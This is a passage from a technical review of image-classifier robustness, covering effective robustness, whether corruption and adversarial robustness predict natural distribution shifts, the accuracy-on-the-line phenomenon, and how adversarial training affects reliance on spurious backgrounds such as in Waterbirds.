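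To test whether nonrobust features are useful on their own, they adapted an earlier experiment on natural images. They took training images that a network had classified correctly, altered each one slightly until the network chose a randomly picked wrong class, and relabelled it with that class. To a specialist, the new training set would look like ordinary images with incorrect labels, since only the nonrobust features matched the new labels. A new network trained on this set still reached 59.2% on unaltered tissue slides with their true labels, where guessing would give 11%. On chest X-rays it reached 81.6%, against 50% for guessing.

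Next, they used TRADES with a budget of 4/255 to train networks that rely mainly on robust features. These networks were less accurate on clean images but more accurate on corrupted ones in four of the five tasks; the exception was chest X-rays. The figures below are percentages for balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight.

| Task | Training | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
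| Tissue slides | Ordinary | 88.6 | 24.9 |
| Tissue slides | Adversarial | 76.1 | 45.8 |
| Retinal scans | Ordinary | 82.9 | 27.7 |
| Retinal scans | Adversarial | 72.6 | 60.9 |

The 33-point gain on retinal scans is far larger than any average gain Kireev and colleagues found, even though the budget was four times their best one for $\ell_\infty$ attacks. One likely reason is that the ordinary networks did so badly on corrupted medical images that there was much more to gain than to lose. Mouton and colleagues used only 32-by-32-pixel images and one type of convolutional network, and they did not compare adversarial training with training on varied distortions, which had done better on photographs. They also averaged over all the corruptions, including contrast changes, so their figures could hide a loss on low contrast like the one found with photographs.

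## Do models that resist synthetic perturbations cope better with natural shifts?

Models that resist synthetic perturbations mostly do not cope better with natural shifts than other models that are equally accurate on ordinary images. A model that does well on noise, blur or attacks often does well on newly collected photographs too, but usually because it is a better classifier overall. However, adversarially trained networks are steadier across neighbouring video frames, and a few are unusually good at recognising drawings and sculptures.

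### Separating robustness from accuracy

Taori and colleagues use two hypothetical models to illustrate the problem with ranking models by accuracy on shifted data. The first model's accuracy falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on shifted data, while the second's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model ranks higher even though its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

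Their measure of effective robustness avoids this. Let $\mathrm{acc}_1$ be accuracy on the standard test and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ accuracy on the shifted one. Let $\beta(x)$ be the shifted accuracy of a typical model with standard accuracy $x$, estimated from models that nobody designed for robustness. Effective robustness is the difference:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

To estimate $\beta$, they convert each accuracy $a$ to log-odds, $\mathrm{logit}(a)=\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, and fit a straight line. The conversion stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain.

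Suppose the line is $\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_2)=\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_1)-0.6$. A model at 76% has log-odds of 1.15, and subtracting 0.6 gives 0.55, or 63.5%. If the model scores 66% on the shifted data, its $\rho$ is about +2.5 points. A model at 88% should reach about 80.1%, a drop of 7.9 points, compared with 12.5 for the model at 76%. Yet neither model has any effective robustness if it lands on the line. Because the drop tends to shrink as accuracy rises, it is a poor measure of robustness when models differ in accuracy.

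A high $\rho$ is not enough to make a training method useful, because the method may lower both accuracies. Taori and colleagues add relative robustness, which compares a model $f'$ with the same model $f$ before the change:

$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f).$$

Using the same invented line, suppose adversarial training lowers the 76% model's standard accuracy to 62%, and the new model scores 55% on shifted data. A typical model at 62% would score 47.2% on shifted data, so $\rho$ is +7.8 points. The original model would score 63.5%, so $\tau$ is −8.5 points. The new model loses less accuracy under shift than expected for its standard accuracy, but it is less accurate than the original on both tests.

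### The comparison of 204 ImageNet models

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test settings. They fitted the baseline to 78 ordinary models, and the linear fit for ImageNetV2 was almost perfect ($r^2=1.00$). The other models used adversarial training, special data augmentation or extra training images. The synthetic tests included 38 variants of image corruption and four PGD attacks, with $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 0.5/255 and 2/255 and $\ell_2$ budgets of 0.1 and 0.5.

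Among the models outside the baseline group, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to attacks. The table gives a few models as examples of how weakly the scores are related. Its first three columns are accuracies in per cent, and the last is in percentage points.

| Model | ImageNet | Corruptions (average) | Attacks (average) | ρ on ImageNetV2 |
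|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 41.6 | 21.2 | −0.8 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 58.3 | 33.7 | −0.1 |
| ResNet-50, trained on four corruptions | 72.7 | 51.8 | 22.9 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training at 4/255 | 62.4 | 32.4 | 60 | 0.5 |
| ResNeXt-101, pretrained on a billion Instagram images | 85.1 | 64.8 | 24.4 | 1.5 |

DeepAugment creates distorted training images by altering the internals of an image-to-image network. Together with AugMix, it raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on corruptions by almost 17 points, but it raised the model's effective robustness on ImageNetV2 by only 0.7 points. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 65% has a standard error of about half a point, so most of the $\rho$ values in the table are hard to distinguish from zero.

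Extra training data was the only measure that helped on several natural shifts, and it didn't always help. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness ($\rho$) of 2.1 points on ImageNetV2, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from a private Google collection had −0.2. Even in the best case, a very large network trained with that collection, the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 shrank only from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Dataset size alone doesn't seem to explain the gains. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on random fractions of ImageNet, down to one thirty-second of the images, accuracy fell but effective robustness didn't change.

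ImageNetV2 is only one natural shift, and a mild one. The next table gives correlations for seven natural shifts. These come from a companion analysis, whose ImageNetV2 values differ slightly from those above. ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust are sets of video clips. The "anchor frames" rows are based on one frame per clip, and the "worst frame" rows on the worst prediction among that frame and its neighbours.

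| Natural shift | Correlation with corruptions | Correlation with attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchor frames | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, anchor frames | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst frame | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| YTBB-Robust, worst frame | 0.52 | 0.70 |

Not every natural shift gives the near-zero figures seen for ImageNetV2. On video, corruption scores are moderately informative, and attack scores are strongly related to worst-frame results. Robustness to fog and low contrast, however, correlates negatively with those results (−0.5 to −0.64). This fits the trade-off that Yin and colleagues found, since the adversarially trained networks that are steady from frame to frame also do badly in fog and low contrast.

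Some single corruptions predict natural shifts better than the average across corruptions does. Brightness has a correlation of 0.56 with ImageNetV2 when the test uses the published ImageNet-C files, which are JPEG-compressed, but only 0.34 when the program applies it in memory without that compression. Because the correlation depends so much on file format, it is a weak basis for choosing a model.

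Even when robustness to a corruption correlates with robustness to a natural shift, training on that corruption may not improve robustness to the shift. A network trained on images with altered colour saturation lost 1 point when tested on that corruption, compared with 12 for an ordinary network. On the video test, it lost 18 points and the ordinary network lost 19. An earlier study had reported correlations near 0.95 between accuracy on colour changes and robustness on video, but Taori and colleagues found values between about 0.1 and 0.5. They attribute the difference partly to more careful cleaning of the video data and partly to the earlier study not fully accounting for standard accuracy, which raises both scores.

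### Where adversarial training does help

On the worst-frame test, adversarially trained models had an average $\rho$ of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. This is the natural test most like an attack, because it scores the worst case among images that look nearly the same to a person.

But the gain rarely makes an adversarially trained network the better choice. Adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks can be compared directly with the same network trained normally. Their average $\tau$ was −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust. Their predictions changed less from frame to frame, but they mislabelled so many anchor frames that they were usually less accurate under the shift than the normally trained network.

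Results were better on ImageNet-R, the set of paintings, toys and other renditions. One adversarially trained network had a $\rho$ of 22.7 points and a $\tau$ of 5.7, so it was more accurate than its ordinary counterpart on these images. It also contains denoising layers, which smooth the network's internal features, so adversarial training may not account for the whole gain. Networks from the same project also had positive $\rho$ and $\tau$ on ImageNet-Sketch.

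Other methods also worked on renditions. DeepAugment with AugMix reached an effective robustness $\rho$ of 11.2 points. AdvProp, which uses adversarial examples as additional training images, had a $\rho$ of 7.5 and the highest accuracy of any model trained without extra data, 57.8%. Some models trained on Instagram images reached a $\rho$ of up to 29.1, but nobody outside the company knew how many drawings and sculptures their training data contained. Across all the models, corruption robustness had a correlation of only 0.35 with effective robustness on ImageNet-R. The correlation was 0.76 among models with robustness interventions other than adversarial training, so for those models a corruption test was quite a good guide to robustness on renditions.

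### Would a broader set of corruptions predict better?

Taori and colleagues tested averages over a fixed list of corruptions, and a different list might do better. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, argue that the usual lists have too many corruptions of the same kind. They measured the overlap between each pair of 40 corruptions, meaning how much training on one improves accuracy on the other. They then grouped corruptions with similar patterns of overlap into six categories. Five can be interpreted as spatial transformations, blurs, lighting changes, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions, and the sixth is mixed.

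Next they built thousands of random test sets, varying the number of corruption categories and the number of corruptions per category. For each test set, they measured the accuracy drops of 21 models and correlated them with the same models' drops on five natural shifts: ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch. The table gives the average correlation over the five shifts.

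| Categories in the test set | Corruptions from each | Total corruptions | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.668 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.694 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.716 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.720 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 0.740 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 0.748 |

Among sets of equal size, those covering more categories of corruption always did better. When Laugros and colleagues replaced corruptions at random, so that some categories had many more members than others, the average fell from 0.740 to as low as 0.680. Neither ImageNet-C nor ImageNet-P, a related test with sequences of slightly altered images, averaged more than 0.702. The broad sets had their largest advantage on ImageNet-R, with 0.707 against 0.565 or less for the existing sets. On ImageNetV2 the existing sets did better, with at least 0.857 against 0.785, and they could not explain why.

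All these correlations are much higher than those of Taori and colleagues, but Laugros and colleagues used the raw drop in accuracy instead of $\rho$. The raw drop tends to be smaller for more accurate models, whatever the shift. Laugros and colleagues acknowledge that comparing drops requires models of similar standard accuracy, and say that theirs qualify. Yet their models include a ResNet-18 and a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on a large weakly labelled collection, and networks of these types score 69.8% and 84.2% on ImageNet in Taori and colleagues' tables. Standard accuracy therefore probably explains a good part of the correlations. It is less likely to explain why breadth and balance help, since the study tested the same 21 models on every test set. The results are a good reason to build broader corruption tests, but they don't refute the finding that corruption scores add little to standard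 accuracy.

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) tested models trained on Cityscapes, a set of photographs of city streets, on both synthetic corruptions and ACDC, which contains real street images in fog, rain, snow and darkness. It reports a very strong positive correlation between the two scores, and a slightly higher one when the synthetic score is the worst case over the corruptions rather than the mean. It concludes that researchers don't need to collect real images like these, which goes further than the evidence. The correlation is between raw scores, so better models could do better on both tests for reasons unrelated to robustness. Bad weather is also the natural shift that synthetic weather and noise most resemble, so the result tells us little about other shifts, such as new viewpoints or drawings.

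Averages can also hide differences between models. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that applies a shift gradually, found that model rankings can change as the shift gets stronger. Rankings also changed across seven levels of contrast from ImageNet-C. In a separate training test, a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on an equal mixture of synthetic and ImageNet images improved on a real shifted dataset, with no significant loss on ImageNet. Synthetic data that imitates a particular natural shift may therefore help with it, even where general corruption scores predict little.

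### The same question after fine-tuning

Pretrained models are usually adapted to another task before they are used on shifted data. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) studied this case by fine-tuning more than 31,000 networks from nine ImageNet-pretrained architectures, using 36 datasets in ten tasks. Each network was fine-tuned on one dataset and tested on others with the same labels, for example clip art after photographs, or animals at a new camera site. This gave 172 pairs of in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) data.

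For each network they recorded classification error, log-likelihood, error under attack, calibration (how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right), and demographic disparity (here, how differently the model treats two groups of images that an algorithm picks out). They also measured most of these on corrupted images.

They first used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that explain many measurements at once. It approximates each measurement $c_i$ as a weighted sum,

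$$c_i\approx\lambda_{i1}f_1+\lambda_{i2}f_2+\dots+\lambda_{ik}f_k,$$

where the $f$'s are the hidden factors, shared by all the measurements, and the weights $\lambda$ show how much each factor contributes. Four factors were enough for the 16 measurements. One accounted for ID error and log-likelihood together with error on attacked and corrupted images. A separate factor appeared only in the OOD measurements, and the remaining two corresponded to calibration and disparity. Scores on attacked and corrupted ID images had almost no share in the OOD factor. Statistically, they behaved like further measurements of ordinary accuracy.

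In their second analysis, Wenzel and colleagues measured how well each score predicts OOD error. They computed rank correlations within each pair of datasets and averaged them over tasks. OOD error had an average correlation of about 0.49 with ID error and 0.44 with error on corrupted images. When they removed the part of OOD error that a straight-line fit to ID error explains, a correction similar to effective robustness, the correlation for corrupted images fell to 0.01. Error under attack also added little or nothing. Accuracy on other OOD datasets from the same task was by far the best predictor. Someone who expects a shift therefore learns more from a modest collection of real shifted images than from synthetic distortions.

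The result for attacks is weaker than it looks because the attacks were so small. Their $\ell_2$ budgets were only 0.001 and 0.02, whereas Taori and colleagues used up to 0.5 and a common standard for robust models is 2. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image with values from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.02 moves each value by about a hundredth of a brightness step. Except in very fragile networks, error under such a faint attack could hardly differ much from ordinary error. None of the fine-tuning methods was adversarial training. The study therefore shows that faint attacks on ordinary networks add little information about natural shifts, but leaves open whether networks built to resist strong attacks would do better. The conclusion about corruptions is firmer because those tests used the full range of severities.

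Corruption scores predicted OOD accuracy better when models were trained on artificial images, such as sketches and simulations, and tested on real photographs than the other way around. Fine-tuning with RandAugment or AugMix, which distort the training images, generally raised accuracy on both ID data and natural shifts, most clearly when training images were scarce. Training on distorted images can therefore be worthwhile, even though accuracy on distorted images is a poor way to compare models.

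Ordinary ImageNet accuracy was among the more useful figures for choosing a pretrained model, even after the correction for in-distribution error. Scores on ImageNet's shifted test sets added little because they tracked ImageNet accuracy almost exactly. A good result on ImageNetV2 or ImageNet-R is therefore not good evidence that a model will withstand shifts in another task.

Newer work on fine-tuning doesn't yet settle what adversarial training contributes. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) compared ways of adversarially adapting a pretrained vision transformer. Under corruptions and natural shifts, its method, SAFT, lost a smaller share of its accuracy than LoRA, which trains small added matrices, on all five benchmarks. It also lost a smaller share than full adversarial training on three of them. All three methods use adversarial training, so the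 comparison can't show whether it helps. The share of accuracy lost also depends on standard accuracy. On the invented line used earlier, a model with 76% standard accuracy loses 16% of it, while a model with 88% loses 9%.

### Does accuracy always carry over?

Effective robustness is only meaningful if standard accuracy predicts shifted accuracy in a regular way. The strongest evidence that it does comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), who trained more than 3,000 models for *Accuracy on the Line*, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They transformed ID and OOD accuracy with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, which stretches the scale much as the logit does, and plotted one against the other. On many shifts, the points fell close to a straight line. Changing the architecture, the length of training or the amount of ID data moved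 a model along the line rather than off it. The table shows how well a straight line fits ($R^2=1$ is perfect).

| Training data | Shifted test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the original collection | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, similar classes taken from ImageNet | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |
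| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| FMoW, satellite images | later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, wildlife cameras (pretrained models) | new camera sites | 0.881 |
| iWildCam (models trained from scratch) | new camera sites | 0.536 |

Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model. The label $y$ is +1 or −1, and the inputs of each class form a Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions, centred on $y\mu$, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier looks only at the sign of $\theta\cdot x$, where $\theta$ is a direction of length 1, so its accuracy is $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma)$. Now let the shift move the centre to $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and change the spread to $\gamma\sigma$ (here $\beta$ is a constant, not the baseline function). Substituting the new values gives

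$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2)=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1)+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta.$$

The first term is a straight line with the same slope for every classifier. Only the last term can move a classifier off the line, and it is tiny. Two unrelated directions in $d$ dimensions are almost perpendicular, so $\theta\cdot\Delta$ is typically around $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.0026 for a 224 by 224 colour image.

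By the same equation, the line should fail when an attacker who knows $\theta$ chooses $\Delta=-\theta$, which makes the last term nearly 400 times larger and always harmful. This explains how models with equal accuracy on ordinary and naturally shifted data can differ widely under attack. Pretraining can have the opposite effect and put a model above the line, because $\theta\cdot\Delta$ may be positive if the pretraining data contain information about the shift.

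Gaussian noise disrupts the linear relationship between clean and noisy accuracy for another reason. Real images vary much more in some directions than in others, while the noise is equally strong in all directions. Two classifiers can therefore be equally accurate on clean images but differ on noisy ones if one of them depends on directions in which images normally vary little. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images, $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This also helps explain why a training method can improve accuracy on noisy images but not on newly collected photographs.

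The theorem covers linear classifiers and idealised data, and Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions on real data. One was Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides that may contain tumours, where the shifted data come from a hospital that supplied no training images. Models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. Pretraining on ImageNet didn't tighten the relation. Fine-tuned ImageNet models lay on the same line as models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, but on a different line on the wildlife images. ImageNet models that classified CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning also left the usual line. Whether a pretrained model is effectively robust can thus depend on the baseline, a problem discussed further in the section on comparing scores.

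Wenzel and colleagues found that a clear line is only one of four patterns:

- ID and OOD accuracy rise together, as for most pairs of image styles in DomainNet, which includes photographs, paintings and sketches.
- All models have nearly the same high ID accuracy but very different OOD accuracy, as in SVIRO, which simulates the interiors of different cars.
- OOD accuracy is poor whatever the ID accuracy, as for some pairs of camera sites in the wildlife set Terra Incognita.
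- The points form a cloud with no clear trend, as for other pairs of sites in the same set.

They never saw OOD accuracy fall systematically as ID accuracy rose, and so recommended maximising ID accuracy.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, replied that higher ID accuracy does sometimes come with lower OOD accuracy, and that the choice of models had hidden such cases. For example, if cows stand on grass in the training data and on sand in the test data, a network that relies more on the background gains ID accuracy and loses OOD accuracy.

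To look for the pattern, Teney and colleagues took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 with different random seeds, froze their features and retrained only the final layer for 1 to 10 passes through the data. They trained many final layers in the ordinary way, and others with a method that trains 24 at once and penalises them for responding to the same features, which produces a wider range of solutions. For almost every network, there was a region where higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. When they plotted only the ordinarily trained models with the full ten passes, combining all ten networks, the pattern disappeared and left the vertical line that Wenzel and colleagues had seen. They also found inverse relations to some extent in four of five further datasets, without using the method that trains 24 layers at once.

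Teney and colleagues' results show that a trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy exists, but not that it is common or large. On Camelyon17, the ordinary models differed very little in ID accuracy, and the pattern was often visible only in enlarged plots. It became obvious with models that few people would train in practice. Miller and colleagues compared thousands of models with widely varying accuracy, while Teney and colleagues mainly compared versions of one model near the end of training. A better model can be more robust overall even if its last few epochs of training make it less so. This supports the advice to test on held-out OOD data when selecting a checkpoint. Teney and colleagues regard adversarial inputs as an extreme distribution shift, and count the known conflict between clean and robust accuracy as another instance of the same trade-off.

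*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) identifies wrong labels in the training data as one condition that can reverse the relation between ID and OOD accuracy. Its experiments include Colored MNIST, where a digit's colour matches its label more often in training than in testing. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when few labels were wrong, but OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose when many were. The reversal didn't occur when training stopped before the network had fitted the wrong labels. Colored MNIST is an artificial test, but the condition is plausible because large web collections contain many labelling errors.

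### What effectively robust models have in common

If neither corruption scores nor attack scores identify the models above the line, some other property might. In *Models Out of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) used spatial frequency analysis to look for one. This analysis had also helped to explain how adversarial training affects robustness to noise and fog. Each wave that makes up an image has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Phase carries most of the structure that people recognise, such as edges, so they can still see what a photograph shows when its amplitudes are replaced with another photograph's.

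Their test works as follows:

1. Take two images and keep the phases of the first.
2. Change its amplitudes in 100 small steps towards those of the second.
3. Run the classifier on every image along the path.
4. Record how rapidly the predicted probabilities fluctuate, and how many steps pass before the predicted label changes.

A model is insensitive to amplitude if its predictions change smoothly and its label changes late. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues applied the test to 28 ordinary ImageNet models, 5 models trained for corruption robustness and 33 versions of CLIP, each a weighted average of an original model and a copy fine-tuned on ImageNet. ImageNet accuracy predicted most models' accuracy under distribution shift reasonably well, but it was much less reliable for the CLIP versions. For these, insensitivity to amplitude was a strong predictor, often with an $R^2$ of 0.9 or more. But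 all 33 versions came from only three CLIP models, and versions mixed in similar proportions resemble one another, so they amount to far fewer than 33 independent cases.

The study also offers a reason why resistance to noise or attacks rarely helps with repeated datasets. CIFAR-10 differs from CIFAR-10.1, a dataset made by repeating its collection process, mainly in low frequencies. Changes in brightness and contrast are also mainly low-frequency, whereas Yin and colleagues showed that noise training and adversarial training mostly help at high frequencies. Networks did better when the frequencies of the training distortions were closer to those of the shifted images. But frequency leaves much unexplained. When Fridovich-Keil and colleagues removed up to 95% of the weights from CIFAR-10 networks, the amplitude and phase tests mostly failed to predict accuracy on high-frequency corruptions.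 No single measure, including ID accuracy, was consistently the best predictor across all their models and shifts.

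## When does adversarial training make a model rely more on misleading cues?

Adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ budget usually makes an image classifier rely more on misleading cues such as backgrounds. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget the results are mixed, and theory suggests they depend on how prominent the cue is and how often it agrees with the label. This reliance may be one reason adversarially trained networks seldom do better under natural shifts.

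### Birds on the wrong background

A spurious feature is correlated with the label in the training data but may not be elsewhere. A core feature determines the label. The standard example is the Waterbirds dataset, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting photographed birds onto pictures of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. About 95% of the training images show a bird on the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 show a waterbird on land.

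Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on these images with ordinary training. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. It had classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but this didn't carry over to new images. When they instead minimised the loss on the worst combination and strongly penalised large weights, the same architecture reached 84.6% on the worst combination and 96.6% on average. The images therefore contain enough information about the birds, but ordinary training doesn't make the network use it.

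The exact figures are slightly unreliable because the dataset has some wrong labels. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), it labels three landbird species as waterbirds.

### Why an attack can make a background useful

In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) studied the effect of attacks in a linear model. The model predicts a number $y$ as a weighted sum of Gaussian features $x$. The true $y$ depends only on the core features and noise, but the spurious features are correlated with the core ones. With unlimited data, ordinary training would give the spurious features no weight.

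An attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ in the $\ell_p$ norm can change the prediction $\theta\cdot x$ by at most $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$, where $1/p+1/q=1$. The worst attack adds this amount to whatever error the model already makes, so the squared error becomes $(|y-\theta\cdot x|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q)^2$. Without an attack, the error is Gaussian with some variance $\sigma_\theta^2$, and its average size is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sigma_\theta$. The expected loss under attack is therefore

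$$L(\theta)=\sigma_\theta^2+2\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\varepsilon\,\sigma_\theta\|\theta\|_q+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_q^2.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the other two penalise large weights. Moayeri and colleagues prove this formula and also prove that the loss is convex, so a computer can reliably find its minimum.

The penalty uses a different norm from the attack, except when $p=2$. Suppose a bird's shape and its background nearly always agree. A model can put a weight of 1 on shape, or use both cues so that each contributes half of the output, and its predictions will be nearly the same. If the background feature has three times the scale of the shape feature, it needs only a third as much weight to contribute its half. The table shows $\|\theta\|_q$ in each case.

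| Attack | What the penalty measures | Shape only | Both cues, equal scale | Both cues, background at three times the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | largest weight | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $\ell_2$ | length of the weight vector | 1 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | sum of absolute weights | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

Using both core and spurious (background) features lowers the penalty for $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, whichever features have the larger scale. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, it helps only if the spurious features have the larger scale. Moayeri and colleagues explain the difference as a game between the model and the attacker. If the model uses only core features, an $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ attacker puts the whole budget into changing them, so the model benefits from also using the unchanged spurious features. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change every feature by $\varepsilon$ at once,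 so using spurious features helps only if they are large enough that such a change has little effect.

The formula is proved, but the general claims about norms and scale rest on this reasoning and on numerical solutions. Moayeri and colleagues minimised the loss for a model with two core and three spurious features, and measured the spurious features' share of the total squared weight. With $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, this share rose with the attack budget. With $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the model relied on the spurious features only after the researchers increased the scale of those features. When they then disrupted the correlations in the simulated data, models that used all the features were consistently more vulnerable than models that used only core features.

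The analysis assumes that data are unlimited and that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input. The second assumption can fail, for example when the misleading cue is a colour that covers the bird itself.

With few examples, adversarial training can make a model rely less on the true cue, even when no other cue is correlated with the label in general. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, proved this for a linear classifier with fewer training examples than input dimensions. One dimension contains the true signal, which separates the two classes by a distance $r$, and the rest are random noise. If the training attacks shift the signal by up to $\varepsilon$, the classifier's weight on it, relative to the noise, is proportional to $r-2\varepsilon$. With $r=12$ and $\varepsilon=4.5$, this relative weight is a quarter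 of what it would be without attacks. The classifier then relies more on accidental patterns in the noise, and its error rises even under the attack it trained against.

They found similar harm on real bird images. When the attacks darkened or brightened the bird, adversarial training raised error under attack with fewer than about 200 training images but lowered it with more. The backgrounds were random, so the experiment can't show whether adversarial training makes a model rely more on them.

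### Tests on pretrained classifiers

Moayeri and colleagues also tested their predictions on real networks. They took 20 ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 classifiers that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet, with five $\ell_2$ budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five $\ell_\infty$ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. They compared each with a network of the same architecture trained without adversarial examples.

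The clearest evidence comes from swapping backgrounds. ImageNet-9, a dataset from *Noise or Signal* (2020), groups ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes. One version replaces each picture's background with one from another picture of the same class, and another version uses a background from a random class. The drop in accuracy from the first version to the second, called the background gap, measures how much a network depends on a background that fits the class. For Waterbirds, Moayeri and colleagues trained a new final layer on each network's frozen features and compared accuracy on matching and mismatched backgrounds.

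| Test | $\ell_2$ networks with a larger gap than the ordinary one | $\ell_\infty$ networks with a larger gap |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The ResNet-50 trained with the largest $\ell_2$ budget lost 18.9% of its accuracy when backgrounds were randomized, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50. Losses generally grew with the budget. The $\ell_\infty$ counts are roughly what we would expect if $\ell_\infty$ training had no consistent effect.

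Lower clean accuracy could explain part of the result. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 75.8% on ImageNet, and the one trained with the largest $\ell_2$ budget scored 56.1%. *Noise or Signal* found that better classifiers were less affected by background changes, so a less accurate network might depend more on backgrounds regardless of how it was trained. But the $\ell_\infty$ networks lost about as much clean accuracy (a ResNet-50 trained with the largest budget scored 54.5%) and showed a weaker effect. The difference between the norms therefore needs another explanation, and the linear model offers one.

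*A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) introduced a third test, relative foreground sensitivity, which measures how sensitive a network is to the object compared with the background. Researchers add noise to each separately and compare how much accuracy drops, adjusting for the network's general tolerance of noise. On RIVAL10, a ten-class dataset, Moayeri and colleagues found that both kinds of adversarial training reduced sensitivity to the object relative to the background. On a similar test with all 1,000 ImageNet classes, only $\ell_2$ training did so consistently. They suggest that backgrounds differ less between 1,000 fine-grained classes than between ten broad ones, so the spurious features have a smaller scale. That would fit the theory, but they didn't measure the scale.

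Their evidence from natural shift is weaker. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs taken in people's homes, adversarially trained networks kept a smaller fraction of their ImageNet accuracy than ordinary networks did. The fraction was roughly constant on images with noise, blur and digital corruptions, which leave the link between object and background intact. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that broken correlations caused the extra loss on ObjectNet. But some of that loss could come from the networks' lower ImageNet accuracy, because comparing fractions doesn't fully correct for it. On the invented line from the earlier illustration of effective robustness, a typical model at 75.8% keeps 83% of its accuracy under shift, while one at 56.1% keeps only 73%. ObjectNet also changes viewpoint and rotation, so its results can't isolate the effect of backgrounds.

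Further tests on wider ResNets and five other architectures generally supported the findings for $\ell_2$ training. In some cases, though, $\ell_\infty$ training seemed to reduce reliance on backgrounds, which the linear theory didn't explain. *Corner Cases* (2025) cites evidence that the training data affect this reliance more than the training method does.

### A spurious cue can also protect against attacks

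Moayeri and colleagues found that relying on a spurious feature can make a network less vulnerable to attack, although some researchers had argued that it makes networks more vulnerable. They tinted CIFAR-10 images red or green so that the tint usually indicated which half of the classes an image belonged to, and trained ResNet-18 networks on them without attacks. The networks were more accurate when the tint was more reliable, both on clean images and under attack. The gain under attack was up to four times the gain on clean images.

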